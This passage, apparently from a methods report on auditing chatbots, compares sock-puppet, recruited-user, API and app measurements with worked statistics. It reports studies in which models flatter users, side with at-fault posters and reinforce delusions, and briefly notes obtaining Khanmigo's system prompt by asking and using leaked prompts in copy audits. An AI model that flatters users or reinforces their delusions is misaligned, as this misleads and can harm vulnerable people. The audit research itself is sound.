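where p_i is the share of all recommendations that went to item i. If everybody gets the same five items, H is ln 5, or 1.61. If all 500 recommendations are different, it is ln 500, or 6.21. On all nine questions and all three measures, real users' answers varied more than the API's. When asked for companies the user might like, the API recommended Tesla in 93 per cent of answers and Patagonia in 91 per cent. Among real users the figures were 35 and 37 per cent. The paper doesn't specify which chatbot these figures describe.

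The profile puppets tended to vary even more than the real users. One likely reason is that each puppet's description sat directly before the question, whereas a real user's saved details may have nothing to do with the question. The researchers also built each profile by joining a random persona to five random sentences about a person. The paper's examples of the two parts, a mayor working on village health services and a retired grandparent of eight, would make an unusual user if combined. Puppets can vary by the right amount and still give the wrong answers, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo acknowledge that the distributions would have to match.

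### Knowledge questions and chance

On one of the two MMLU questions, real users received all four possible answers. The profile puppets' answers were spread almost as widely but were correct more often. The researchers had deliberately chosen benchmark questions on which the API's answers already varied, so the result shows that users can get different answers to a factual question, but not how often this happens.

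A larger test used 514 MMLU questions, with ten puppets of each kind instead of real users. On 23 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave the history puppets at least one answer that did not appear in ten plain API runs. The figure for the profile puppets was 13 per cent. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 25 per cent with history puppets and 22 per cent with profile puppets.

Some of these new answers would have appeared without any puppets. Suppose the model chooses a certain wrong option with probability q each time. The probability that ten plain runs miss it and ten more plain runs include it is

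(1 − q)¹⁰ × [1 − (1 − q)¹⁰]

which reaches its maximum of 25 per cent when q is about 6.7 per cent. If a fifth of the questions had one such option, a second set of plain runs would give new answers on 5 per cent of all questions. Chance is unlikely to account for the full 23 per cent, because a large share of the questions would need options in this narrow range. But the researchers report no second set of ten plain runs, which would have served as a twin control, so nobody knows how much of the 23 per cent to subtract.

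The scores are stronger evidence. All of Gemini 2.0 Flash's puppets scored lower than any of its plain runs, and ten scores will all fall below ten others by chance only about once in 185,000 times. The difference was large enough to matter for rankings, since the variation among the puppets was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard that uses these questions. However, a long, irrelevant conversation may simply distract the model, which would lower the score regardless of whose conversation it was.

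### How far the field study generalises

In the field study, the researchers had participants switch memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions. Both steps would tend to make the accounts more personalised than they had been before the study. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished. Those who dropped out mentioned slow chatbots and reluctance to create an account or log in. Some of those who stayed may have had very little history, which would have reduced the personalisation.

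Participants also made mistakes that a script would not. When the researchers checked 50 shared links to ChatGPT conversations, 32 worked and contained the right question. In four of the 32, the participant had not started a new chat as instructed, so earlier questions could have influenced the answer and added variation that the researchers attributed to the user.

The equal quotas are useful for comparing the four groups but don't represent the population of users. The sample also leaned towards people aged 25 to 44 and left out other ethnic groups.

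Both models are now obsolete, and ChatGPT's memory has changed. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. If those figures are accurate, personalisation probably affects more answers now than it did in the field study. The 35 per cent for Tesla is best read as evidence that real users' answers can differ greatly from the API's, not as an estimate for any current chatbot.

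### The third arm

The comparison's biggest weakness is that it changes two things at once. The real users had personal histories, and they also used the chat app, which has its own system prompt, settings and tools. Either difference could have reduced Tesla's share from 93 to 35 per cent.

A third arm, in which the auditor asks the same questions through fresh accounts in the app, would separate them. If r stands for the rate in each arm, the total difference is

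r_users − r_API = (r_users − r_fresh) + (r_fresh − r_API)

The first bracket is the effect of personalisation and the second is the effect of the access surface. Personalisation would account for 55 of the 58 points if fresh accounts had recommended Tesla 90 per cent of the time, but only five if they had recommended it 40 per cent of the time. With 400 answers in each arm, the standard error of that five-point difference would be 3.4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

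The dating-app answers show how easily the two effects can be confused. ChatGPT recommended an app aimed at queer people to 14 of 77 queer participants (18 per cent), while GPT-4o mini never did so through the API. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, whose 2026 follow-up appears to use the same field data, take this as a sign of at least minimal personalisation. But ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, which mainly queer men use, to 60 participants (about 15 per cent of all ChatGPT participants), of whom only two identified as queer men. Queer participants therefore received such recommendations hardly more often than participants overall. The difference between ChatGPT and the API seems a better explanation than the users' identities.

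Wang, Baumann and colleagues have since run two of the three arms on newer models. They used new accounts with personalisation switched off and opened a fresh browser profile for each trial, in case the companies recognised a returning browser. The API still scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine benchmarks, a difference that users' histories cannot explain. Scores did not differ significantly between accounts, so an auditor can probably treat fresh accounts of the same kind as interchangeable. The gap between the API and the chat interface can be much larger for particular behaviours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred people to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API.

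A fresh account on a university server still differs from real users in location, device and perhaps subscription. Recruited users can remove these differences by asking each question twice, in random order, once normally and once in an unpersonalised chat, so that only the personal context changes while the person, place and plan stay the same. OpenAI's and Google's current settings allow this in both apps, apart from the safety exception in ChatGPT. If location counts as personalisation, as in an audit of restaurant recommendations, the auditor also needs the fresh accounts.

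An auditor who collects one answer per user also cannot tell whether the chatbot treats users differently. Suppose 35 per cent of users are told about Tesla. Every user could have a 35 per cent chance of this, or 35 per cent of users could always get Tesla and the rest never. The average is the same, but only the second case involves personalisation. If some participants ask the question twice, each time in a new chat, the auditor can count how often a user's two answers agree about Tesla. In the first case they agree 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5 per cent of the time, and in the second they always agree. Answers from two different users agree 54.5 per cent of the time in both cases. In general, agreement within users exceeds agreement between users by twice the variance of r, each user's rate, across users.

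### Stated identities exaggerate group differences

Auditors who study discrimination often tell the model who the user is. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2025) identified the user's name as a possible source of demographic discrimination. Other researchers have added sentences such as "My name is Emily Miller" or "Keep in mind that I am Black" to the prompt.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues compared these methods with their field data. When the prompt stated the user's gender, GPT-4o mini recommended the film *Little Women* to every woman and no men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98 per cent of men and no women. It recommended *Black Panther* to every user described as Black and to 6 per cent of those described as White. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of 400 users, half of whom were Black.

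The researchers preregistered 22 hypotheses about race and gender and ran a permutation test on each, using the distance between two groups' recommendations as the statistic. Most differences were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to women and men, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and Californian neighbourhoods. The tests could have missed smaller differences. With 200 people in each group, an item that about half of users receive would need a gap of roughly 14 percentage points for an 80 per cent chance of detection, even before any correction for the number of tests.

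A stated identity probably has such a large effect because it suggests that the user wants the answer to depend on it. In ordinary use, the chatbot may have no record of the user's race, or may not treat it as relevant to a question about films. A prompt that states an identity is therefore a reasonable test of how the model responds to people who mention theirs, but a poor way to estimate how the chatbot treats people who don't.

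An auditor cannot confirm that an account is blank by asking the chatbot what it has stored, so asking is no substitute for measuring its behaviour. ChatGPT told 39 per cent of the participants who had entered their name in its custom instructions that it did not know their name. It gave a name to 24 per cent of those who had not entered one, and the name was wrong in 15 of 36 cases. ChatGPT can display the sources behind a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor.

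### Profiles and sycophancy

A blank account may be unrepresentative even when differences between groups are small, because personal context may shift everyone's answers in the same direction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found such a shift in sycophancy, which they defined as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim or self-assessment that it ought to correct or qualify. They wrote 3,298 messages to invite such agreement, each for a particular synthetic persona, and sent them to 14 models with different kinds of text before the messages.

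A matching user profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with the persona also raised it, as did one with a different persona, so the increase doesn't require accurate information about the user. Long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so longer prompts alone cannot explain the increase. An audit of sycophancy that used only blank accounts would probably report too low a rate, and comparing men with women would not reveal the error if both had similar increases.

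The size of the effect in real apps is less certain, because the profile had its largest effect when it came immediately before the message, and the messages were deliberately provocative. Chat apps also choose which details to include and may summarise them first. The experiment shows why a puppet audit needs several controls. Without the mismatched conversation and the impersonal text, the researchers could not have told whether the profile's accuracy, its personal content or its length caused the effect.

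### Puppets, recruits and donors

An auditor who needs users with a history can invent them, recruit them or ask people to donate conversations they have already had. Each approach gives up something different:

| | Realism | Control | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Depends on the invented profile | Auditor can vary one feature at a time | Low through an API, higher in an app | Little risk if the history is invented |
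| Recruited users | Real accounts, but the auditor's questions | Same questions for everyone, accounts as they are | High for each answer | Answers may reveal personal details |
| Donated conversations | Real accounts and real questions | Almost none | Recruitment and careful cleaning | Greatest exposure |

Cost is the main limit on audits with recruited users. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid participants $12 an hour and stopped at 13 prompts each because people in the pilot gave up on longer surveys. At 13 prompts per person, covering the 514 knowledge questions once would take 40 people, and the researchers ruled out a field test of those questions because of the expense. A puppet can go through all 514 and then repeat them with one detail changed.

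An auditor who runs puppets through an API also has to guess how the company stores personal information and inserts it into the prompt. The three puppets in the field study were three such guesses. A puppet with an account in the app uses the company's real memory system, but the auditor has to build up its history through weeks of plausible conversations.

Usage logs could provide more realistic profiles. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) derived profiles from the records of a large Chinese AI assistant, using seven features that include age group, region, education and how heavily the person uses the assistant. Each profile describes one real user, so its features fit together in a way that randomly joined sentences do not. However, the 1,000 published cases are not a random sample of use, because the researchers started from sessions in which users had given negative feedback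 and guaranteed minimum shares for some groups, such as adolescents and rural users. An outside auditor would need the company's logs to build anything similar.

Of the three, only donated conversations contain answers people received to questions they chose to ask. They can also supply prompts for other audits. But the auditor cannot put the same question to everyone, so differences between users' answers may only reflect differences between their questions. The personal context is often missing too. According to OpenAI, a shared link to a ChatGPT conversation doesn't include the memory sources behind the answers, so a reader may see an odd recommendation without the saved memory that explains it.

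Privacy is a problem with recruited users too. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues offered ChatGPT users 40 cents to share their saved memories. The memories revealed detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and information about friends and children, who had not agreed to take part. The researchers did not publish the memories or the full text of the recommendations, because the chatbots often justified their choices with personal details. Other researchers can therefore check which films the chatbots recommended but not the reasons they gave.

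Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest using recruited users to calibrate puppets. The auditor would ask both a small set of questions, adjust the puppets until their answers match the recruits', and then use the puppets for the questions that recruits have no time for. The auditor should keep back some of the recruits' questions for a final check, because puppets that get the same company recommendations as recruits may still get different medical advice. The auditor also needs to recalibrate the puppets whenever the company changes the model or its memory system.

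## Answers from the API and answers from the app

An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot tells its users often queries the API instead of the app. Survey researchers would call the result a coverage error, which means the sampling frame and the target population have different members. A telephone survey that uses a landline directory has this problem, because the directory lists offices and omits people who own only a mobile phone. In an API audit of a chat app, the frame and the population don't overlap at all, since the frame contains only API answers, which app users never see.

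The bias formula breaks down in this case. Every situation in the app has w = 0, so E[w] is zero too. The bias is simply the difference between two averages,

bias = E[r_API] − E[r_app]

where both averages run over the questions people ask in the app. More API queries give a more precise value of E[r_API] but no information about E[r_app]. If the two surfaces behaved alike, the bias would be zero and the API would be a perfect substitute.

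Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that some companies dismissed the news site's findings of inaccurate answers because it had tested their APIs rather than their chatbots. The article's own example partly supports them. Through the API, Claude replied that there were reasonable arguments on several sides of whether climate change is a hoax, while the chatbot at claude.ai firmly rejected the idea. A few answers can't show how often the API and the chatbot disagree. But Anthropic and Meta had also told Proof News that their chatbots' election safeguards did not extend to their APIs, so an API audit of election answers would have tested a system without those safeguards.

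### The layers between the model and the user

Wang, Baumann and colleagues list nine layers that can affect an answer on its way to the user. This table condenses their list and shows how far an outside auditor can make the two surfaces match:

| Layer | In the app | Through the API | Can an auditor match them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own, often hidden | None by default | Partly, with a published or leaked text |
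| Model version | The company's choice | The auditor's choice, by name | Approximately |
| Routing | May depend on plan, account and experiments | May depend on the developer's account | No, but the auditor can keep the plan and account fixed |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Hidden | Partly adjustable | Only by guessing the app's settings |
| Memory and custom instructions | From the user's account | Only what the auditor sends | Yes, by switching them off in the app |
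| Tools such as web search | Often start automatically | Off unless the auditor requests them | Usually |
| Filters | Hidden | Hidden, possibly different | No |
| Servers | Hidden | Hidden, possibly different | No |

An auditor can make the API and the app more alike by adding a system prompt to API requests or by switching off memory and web search in the app. Switching off those features helps to isolate the remaining layers, but it also makes the app less like the one people use.

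Companies disclose little about the layers an outsider can't control. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of the seven companies with a chat app, only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers.

### Seven systems on nine benchmarks

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these layers between 6 March and 24 May 2026. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They sent each system the same prompts five times through its website and five times through the closest matching API model. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then sent the requests within seconds of one another, so an update was unlikely to fall between the website and API requests. The researchers turned off memory and, in ChatGPT and Claude, all tools. They could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not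 to use it.

The nearly 1,500 prompts came from nine benchmarks. The scores below are averages over the seven systems, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | API | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 94.7 | 93.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 |
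| WinoGrande | Filling a gap using common sense | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 |

AITA uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. It pairs each post by someone the forum considered blameless with a rewritten version in which the poster is at fault. A model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the poster both times.

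All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the app, by an average of 3.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Sycophancy accounts for much of the gap, which would average a little over two points without AITA. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both authors in 27 per cent of pairs through the API and 56 per cent in the app, so an API audit would have found about half the app's rate of sycophancy. GPT 5.3 Instant was slightly less sycophantic in the app (29 against 32 per cent), although chance could just about explain the difference.

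Answers in the app were also less consistent than those from the API. Two answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9 per cent of the time through the API and 94.8 per cent in the app. An auditor who used API data to decide how many repeats an app audit needs would therefore choose slightly too few.

The least consistent result was for GPT 5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where accuracy was 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent in the app. The standard error of that difference implies that the difference varied by about 11 points from run to run. It would have varied by about 4 points at most if the 133 answers in each run had varied independently. Something that affected many answers at once, such as the model to which the app sent the questions, probably changed between runs. But across the whole study, the hour of the day explained almost none of the variation in correctness,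 which is some evidence against routine switching to weaker models at busy times.

The ranking of the seven systems also differed between the API and the app. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.52 on average and ranged from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience. The low figure for GSM8K means little, because the systems' API scores were all within about three questions of one another and chance largely determined their order. Some reversals are harder to attribute to chance. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on WinoGrande by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the app.

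Wang and colleagues also compare the gap between API and app scores with the difference between two model versions. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower in the app on a simple average. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, regardless of which scored higher. Wang and colleagues liken the loss in the app to a downgrade of a full version, but GPT 5.4 Instant averaged 1.3 points lower than GPT 5.3 Instant, so a downgrade would have raised the average score.

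### Adding the system prompt to API requests

The hidden system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the gap between API and app, so Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts to their API requests. For the five systems with such a copy, they report that the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual gaps they publish average 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them. They may have calculated their averages differently, but neither pair of figures is evidence that the prompts narrowed the gap much.

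Individual scores moved much more than the averages, in both directions. With the copied prompt, GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on HellaSwag fell from 88 to 63 per cent, while the app scored 91. On AITA, GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 85 to 73, close to the app's 76, but Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 79 to 88, further from the app's 68. System prompts affect the answers, and an outdated or incomplete copy can make the API a worse substitute for the app than using no prompt. The copied prompts did, however, make repeated API answers about as inconsistent as the app's.

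The researchers also varied temperature and reasoning effort for four models on two benchmarks. Temperature did not significantly affect accuracy, and reasoning effort did so in only one of eight tests.

The researchers could not verify that the API and the app ran the same version of each model, so different weights may cause part of the gap. An API audit has the same bias whichever layer causes the gap. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the BBQ questions shared a conversation in the app. The researchers retested two systems with a new conversation for every question, and the scores hardly changed.

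The 3.4-point gap may not apply to ordinary use. The ARC prompts began with 25 sample questions and their answers, which few people would type into a chat app. The accounts all had paid plans, with memory off and tools disabled where possible. The gap for a normal question from a free account could be larger or smaller.

### Long conversations about delusions

Many audits concern behaviour that has no right answer. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Each model had 14 conversations in the app and 14 through the API. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user whose opening message suggested mania, a conspiracy theory or some other odd idea. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The API conversations used the aliases that OpenAI provides for the models in ChatGPT.

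Two assistants graded every answer for harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. Each instance scored between 1 and 3 points. The average scores per answer, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Harmful | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
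| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o's harmful score was 1.7 times as high through the API as in the app, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. ChatGPT-5's harmful score was 0.31 points higher in the app, but the standard error is about 0.8, so there may be no difference. Its helpful score was 1.8 points lower in the app, with a standard error of about 1.0. That difference is better supported but still not firmly established.

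The coverage error also affects the comparison between the models. ChatGPT-5 reduced harmful behaviour by 85 per cent in the API answers but by 69 per cent in the app answers. The finding that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API is much less precise, because it compares 0.81 points per answer with 0.02. Another half-dozen points across the 280 API answers would have halved the ratio.

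The gap for ChatGPT-4o also depended on the length of the conversation. The API began with far more escalation and delusion reinforcement than the app, but after turn 15 the two were about equal. An audit that stopped after five turns would have found a larger gap. Kimi K2, which simulated the user, wrote each message in response to the chatbot's last answer, so the API and the app received identical prompts only on the first turn. An early difference could grow or shrink because the simulated user reacted to it, as a real user might.

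Each group had only 14 conversations, so one or two unusual ones can shift the averages considerably. The two assistants' grades were only moderately correlated (0.52 for harmful and helpful behaviour), and whoever pasted the messages knew whether they were grading answers from the API or the app. But the main results did not change when GPT-5 graded the same answers.

The API also changed over time. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5's API showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour on SpiralBench, the benchmark on which Kirgis and colleagues based their test. By early October, helpful behaviour was more common. The retrained GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI announced on 3 October may be the reason. Anyone who compared API results from August with app results from October would have mistaken this change for a difference between the API and the app.

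Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through OpenRouter, a reseller, which adds another layer that ChatGPT users don't go through. *AgentProv* (2026) compared nine OpenAI models through OpenRouter and the official API and detected no differences, but it tested which tools the models selected, not how they conversed. Some resellers are far less reliable. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), the Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by unofficial resellers matched the official API on only about half of a set of medical exam questions. OpenRouter probably doesn't explain the gap for ChatGPT-4o, but using OpenAI's own API would have removed the doubt.

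### Is the app always stricter?

A company has a reason to moderate its app more strictly than its API, because the public sees the app and associates its answers with the company. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked for such a difference in October 2025. They sent 100 statements on sensitive subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and collected one answer per statement from each surface. Two of the researchers, working together, and two language models then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which the judge considered one surface stricter:

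| Judge | Gemini: app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the apps consistently moderate more than the APIs. Every judge found a difference in that direction, but most of the differences were small. If the app and the API were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about one time in eight, and a split of 6 to 4 would not be unusual. Chance can't explain the difference in Claude's judgements, but those judgements matched the researchers' on only 14 per cent of the ChatGPT pairs.

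A separate classifier, which labelled each answer individually, found more moderation in ChatGPT's app than in its API (86 against 26 per cent) but less in Gemini's app than in its API (78 against 89 per cent). In both cases it found more moderation where the answers were longer, so length may have partly affected its labels. The requests also differed slightly, because a short instruction to respond as an expert went into the system prompt in the API but into the user's message in the app.

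Auditors can't assume that API and app answers differ in the same direction for every chatbot. Scarso and colleagues also found large gaps for chatbots besides Grok. On their scale of support for a pseudo-scientific claim, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website. They ran the APIs at temperature zero and could not set the temperature on the websites, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, an auditor who lowered both API scores on the assumption that the app is safer would have moved Gemini's score further from its website result.

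### Copy audits

Some chatbots have no API. Harvey and colleagues describe a substitute, the copy audit, in which the auditor obtains the chatbot's system prompt and gives it to the underlying model through that model's API. The auditor has to know the model and the prompt, and shouldn't judge the copy on behavior controlled by components it lacks. Harvey and colleagues considered Khanmigo a good candidate because Khan Academy had disclosed which model it uses. In October 2024, Khanmigo also produced a realistic-looking system prompt when they asked for it.

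The researchers tried the method on Amazon's Rufus, which they acknowledge is a poor candidate. Rufus runs on Amazon's own model, so they built a copy using GPT-4o mini and a system prompt from the web that they could not verify. They classed an answer as "unsure" if the chatbot asked for clarification or claimed to lack information. The copy and Rufus agreed on this measure for more than 90 per cent of prompts, and both gave more unsure answers to prompts in minoritised dialects.

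Agreement of 90 per cent can be weak evidence that the copy behaves like the real chatbot, because two unrelated chatbots that were each unsure 5 per cent of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of prompts. It is more informative to check how often the copy is unsure when the real chatbot is. The similar pattern across dialects is also better evidence, because a low rate of unsure answers would not produce it.

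Rufus's clearest failure involved questions without the verb "is", which speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often leave out, as in "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus responded incorrectly to 6 of the 108 product questions that included the verb. For 25 of the 36 questions that omitted it, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. The copy could not have revealed this failure. It had no access to Amazon's catalogue, so Harvey and colleagues could not assess whether its answers were correct.

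The system prompt experiment by Wang and colleagues was in effect a copy audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with much better matched models. The copies still differed significantly from the apps in 22 of 45 comparisons. A copy is probably more useful for finding causes, because the auditor can change one component at a time, as Harvey and colleagues suggest.

### When API answers are enough

An API audit has no coverage error if its conclusion is about the API. Companies sell API access to developers, who need to know how the model behaves there. The climate answer that Proof News received was a poor guide to claude.ai, but a news outlet building its own service on Claude's API could have passed that answer on to readers. An audit of a particular product built on an API also has to include the layers the developer has added.

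API data can also help an auditor form hypotheses about an app, since prompts that cause problems in the API may well cause them in the app. But testing only those prompts in the app is risky, because the app can fail on prompts that the API handles well.

### Calibrating API data with a sample from the app

An auditor who wants to describe the app can still collect most of the data through the API by using what survey researchers call double sampling. The auditor takes the cheaper measurement, from the API, on a large sample and the more expensive one, from the app, on a random part of it.

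Suppose an auditor draws 5,000 prompts and sends them to the API, which refuses 1,050 of them, or 21 per cent. The auditor also sends a random 400 of the prompts to the app, at the same moment as to the API, with these results:

| | App refuses | App answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| API refuses | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| API answers | 40 | 280 | 320 |

The app refused 90 per cent of the prompts that the API refused and 12.5 per cent of those the API answered. At these rates, the app would refuse 0.9 × 1,050 + 0.125 × 3,950 = 1,439 of the 5,000 prompts in the full sample, or 28.8 per cent.

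Without the app data, the auditor would have reported 21 per cent with a 95 per cent margin of 1.1 points, which is precise but probably about 8 points too low. The 400 app answers alone would give 28 per cent with a standard error of 2.2 points. Combining the two sources reduces the standard error to 1.7 points, as precise as about 710 app answers would be. The variance of the combined estimate is approximately

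V(1 − ρ²)/n + Vρ²/N

where n is the number of app prompts, N the number of API prompts, V the variance of the app's answers (here 0.28 × 0.72) and ρ the correlation between the two surfaces' refusals (here 0.69). Because the 400 app prompts dominate the error, even unlimited API queries would only bring it down to 1.6 points. If refusals on the two surfaces were unrelated, the app would refuse about the same share in both rows of the table, and the API data would add nothing.

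App queries take time as well as money. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services or looking like a bot. At that rate, 400 prompts take eight hours and 5,000 take more than four days.

The 400 prompts have to be a random subsample of the full sample. An auditor who retested only the API's refusals would miss the prompts that only the app refuses, which account for about 494 of the estimated 1,439 refusals. The subsample also has to be large enough for each comparison in the audit. If the gap between the API and the app is wider in Spanish than in English, the auditor needs a separate calibration for each language, and 200 prompts per language would give noticeably larger errors than 400 prompts give for both languages combined.

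The choice of accounts determines which users the result describes. Fresh accounts with memory off would correct only for the difference between the API and the app. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) had 15 volunteers give psychological questionnaires to the chatbots they normally used, in apps with memory functions. Answers collected this way mix the effects of personal history and the app, which is an advantage for calibration because ordinary users have histories too.

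A calibration based on refusals can't correct an estimate of false statements, because the gap between the API and the app may be different, or even reversed, for false statements. A calibration also goes out of date when the company updates the API or the app, so in a long audit the auditor has to send a new random subsample of prompts to the app in every round.

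## Choosing prompts when no list of conversations exists

The calculations so far have assumed that the auditor can sample at random from the prompts people really send. No outside auditor can do this, because conversations with a chatbot are private and only the company has a record of them all.

A scraper can sometimes find a shop's product pages by guessing their addresses, because the possible product numbers are limited and the server returns an error page for any not in use. Guessing doesn't work for prompts. A vocabulary of 5,000 common words allows about 10⁷⁴ different strings of 20 words, nearly all of them gibberish. A chatbot also replies to whatever it receives, so its answer doesn't show whether anyone else has ever sent the same prompt.

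An auditor can still write a long list of prompts. Huang and Lam would call this an index, a list of requests that a researcher could send. An index is also a population register only if it is exhaustive, as a complete list of a retailer's product pages would be. A list of prompts is never exhaustive, and it doesn't show how common each prompt is, because a question takes up one line whether a million people ask it or nobody does. Huang and Lam add that it can be hard to say what the units of the population are. For a chatbot they could be messages, conversations or people, and a list of single questions cannot represent a conversation in which later messages depend on earlier ones.

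### Topic lists and variants

Auditors choose prompts much as scrapers find pages without an index, by using markers or following links. Many list topics, such as vaccines, elections and abortion, and write a few questions on each. The topics act as markers, so the questions leave out conversations that the auditor would not have filed under any of them. For example, a parent asking for help with a travel itinerary may mention in passing that the children are skipping their vaccinations. The chatbot's reply matters to an audit of vaccine advice, but a list of vaccine questions is unlikely to include that conversation.

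Other auditors start from a few seed prompts and produce variants by changing a name, rewording the question or asking a language model for similar ones. This resembles following links, because each variant is close to an existing prompt and the method does not reach questions unlike the seeds. Foerderer could measure how much of the games shop such shortcuts missed. Nobody can measure this for prompts, but 2,000 variants of ten seeds may well cover less of real use than 200 questions from 200 people.

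Topic lists and variants tend to leave out the same kinds of conversation. They usually consist of single messages, although people often ask follow-up questions. They also consist of text, while ChatGPT users also send pictures and documents and ask for images. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia use at 7.8 per cent of messages worldwide and more than 10 per cent in Brazil and Colombia.

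Using only English prompts leaves a larger gap. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 1,039,785 conversations in the public log WildChat, of which 478,498 are in English, so an English-only audit would leave out more than half of that log. Translating the English prompts would only partly fix this, because speakers of other languages may ask about different things.

Auditors also write better questions than most users do. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared questions that a language model generated from a collection of documents with questions that people supplied in a survey. The survey queries were short, often a single phrase, and mostly about class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. The generated questions were detailed and spread over the whole collection. A program that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the survey queries and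 0.233 on the generated ones. Nearly half of the survey queries needed live data or a refusal, while the generated questions were all written to be answerable from the documents. The survey took place before the system was in use, so even its queries are only what people expected to ask.

Poorly worded prompts can change an audit's results as well as its realism. Amazon's Rufus failed on most product questions that omitted the verb "is". An auditor who corrected the grammar of every prompt would have missed this failure.

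*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes test sets that combine almost unedited questions from places where people really ask them, expert questions about situations that ordinary users seldom raise, and synthetic prompts that fill the remaining gaps. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the test sets deliberately contain more high-risk prompts than real use does, so their average error rate does not estimate how often users meet an error. The organisation also keeps its prompts secret so that companies cannot tune their models to them, which prevents outsiders from judging how realistic the prompts are.

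### Public logs

Auditors who would rather not invent prompts can take them from a log of real conversations. The best known is WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and gave people free access to ChatGPT's models if they agreed to have their conversations collected. The first version has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025.

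The other large log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on a demonstration website where visitors could try different models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), these visitors came mainly to evaluate models, while WildChat's users had tasks to do. The LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and ill-defined requests. *RAW* (2026) points out that the LMSYS release also has no timestamps or user identifiers, so an auditor can't tell whether a hundred similar prompts came from a hundred people or from one person testing a model. WildChat has timestamps and a coded form of each user's internet address.

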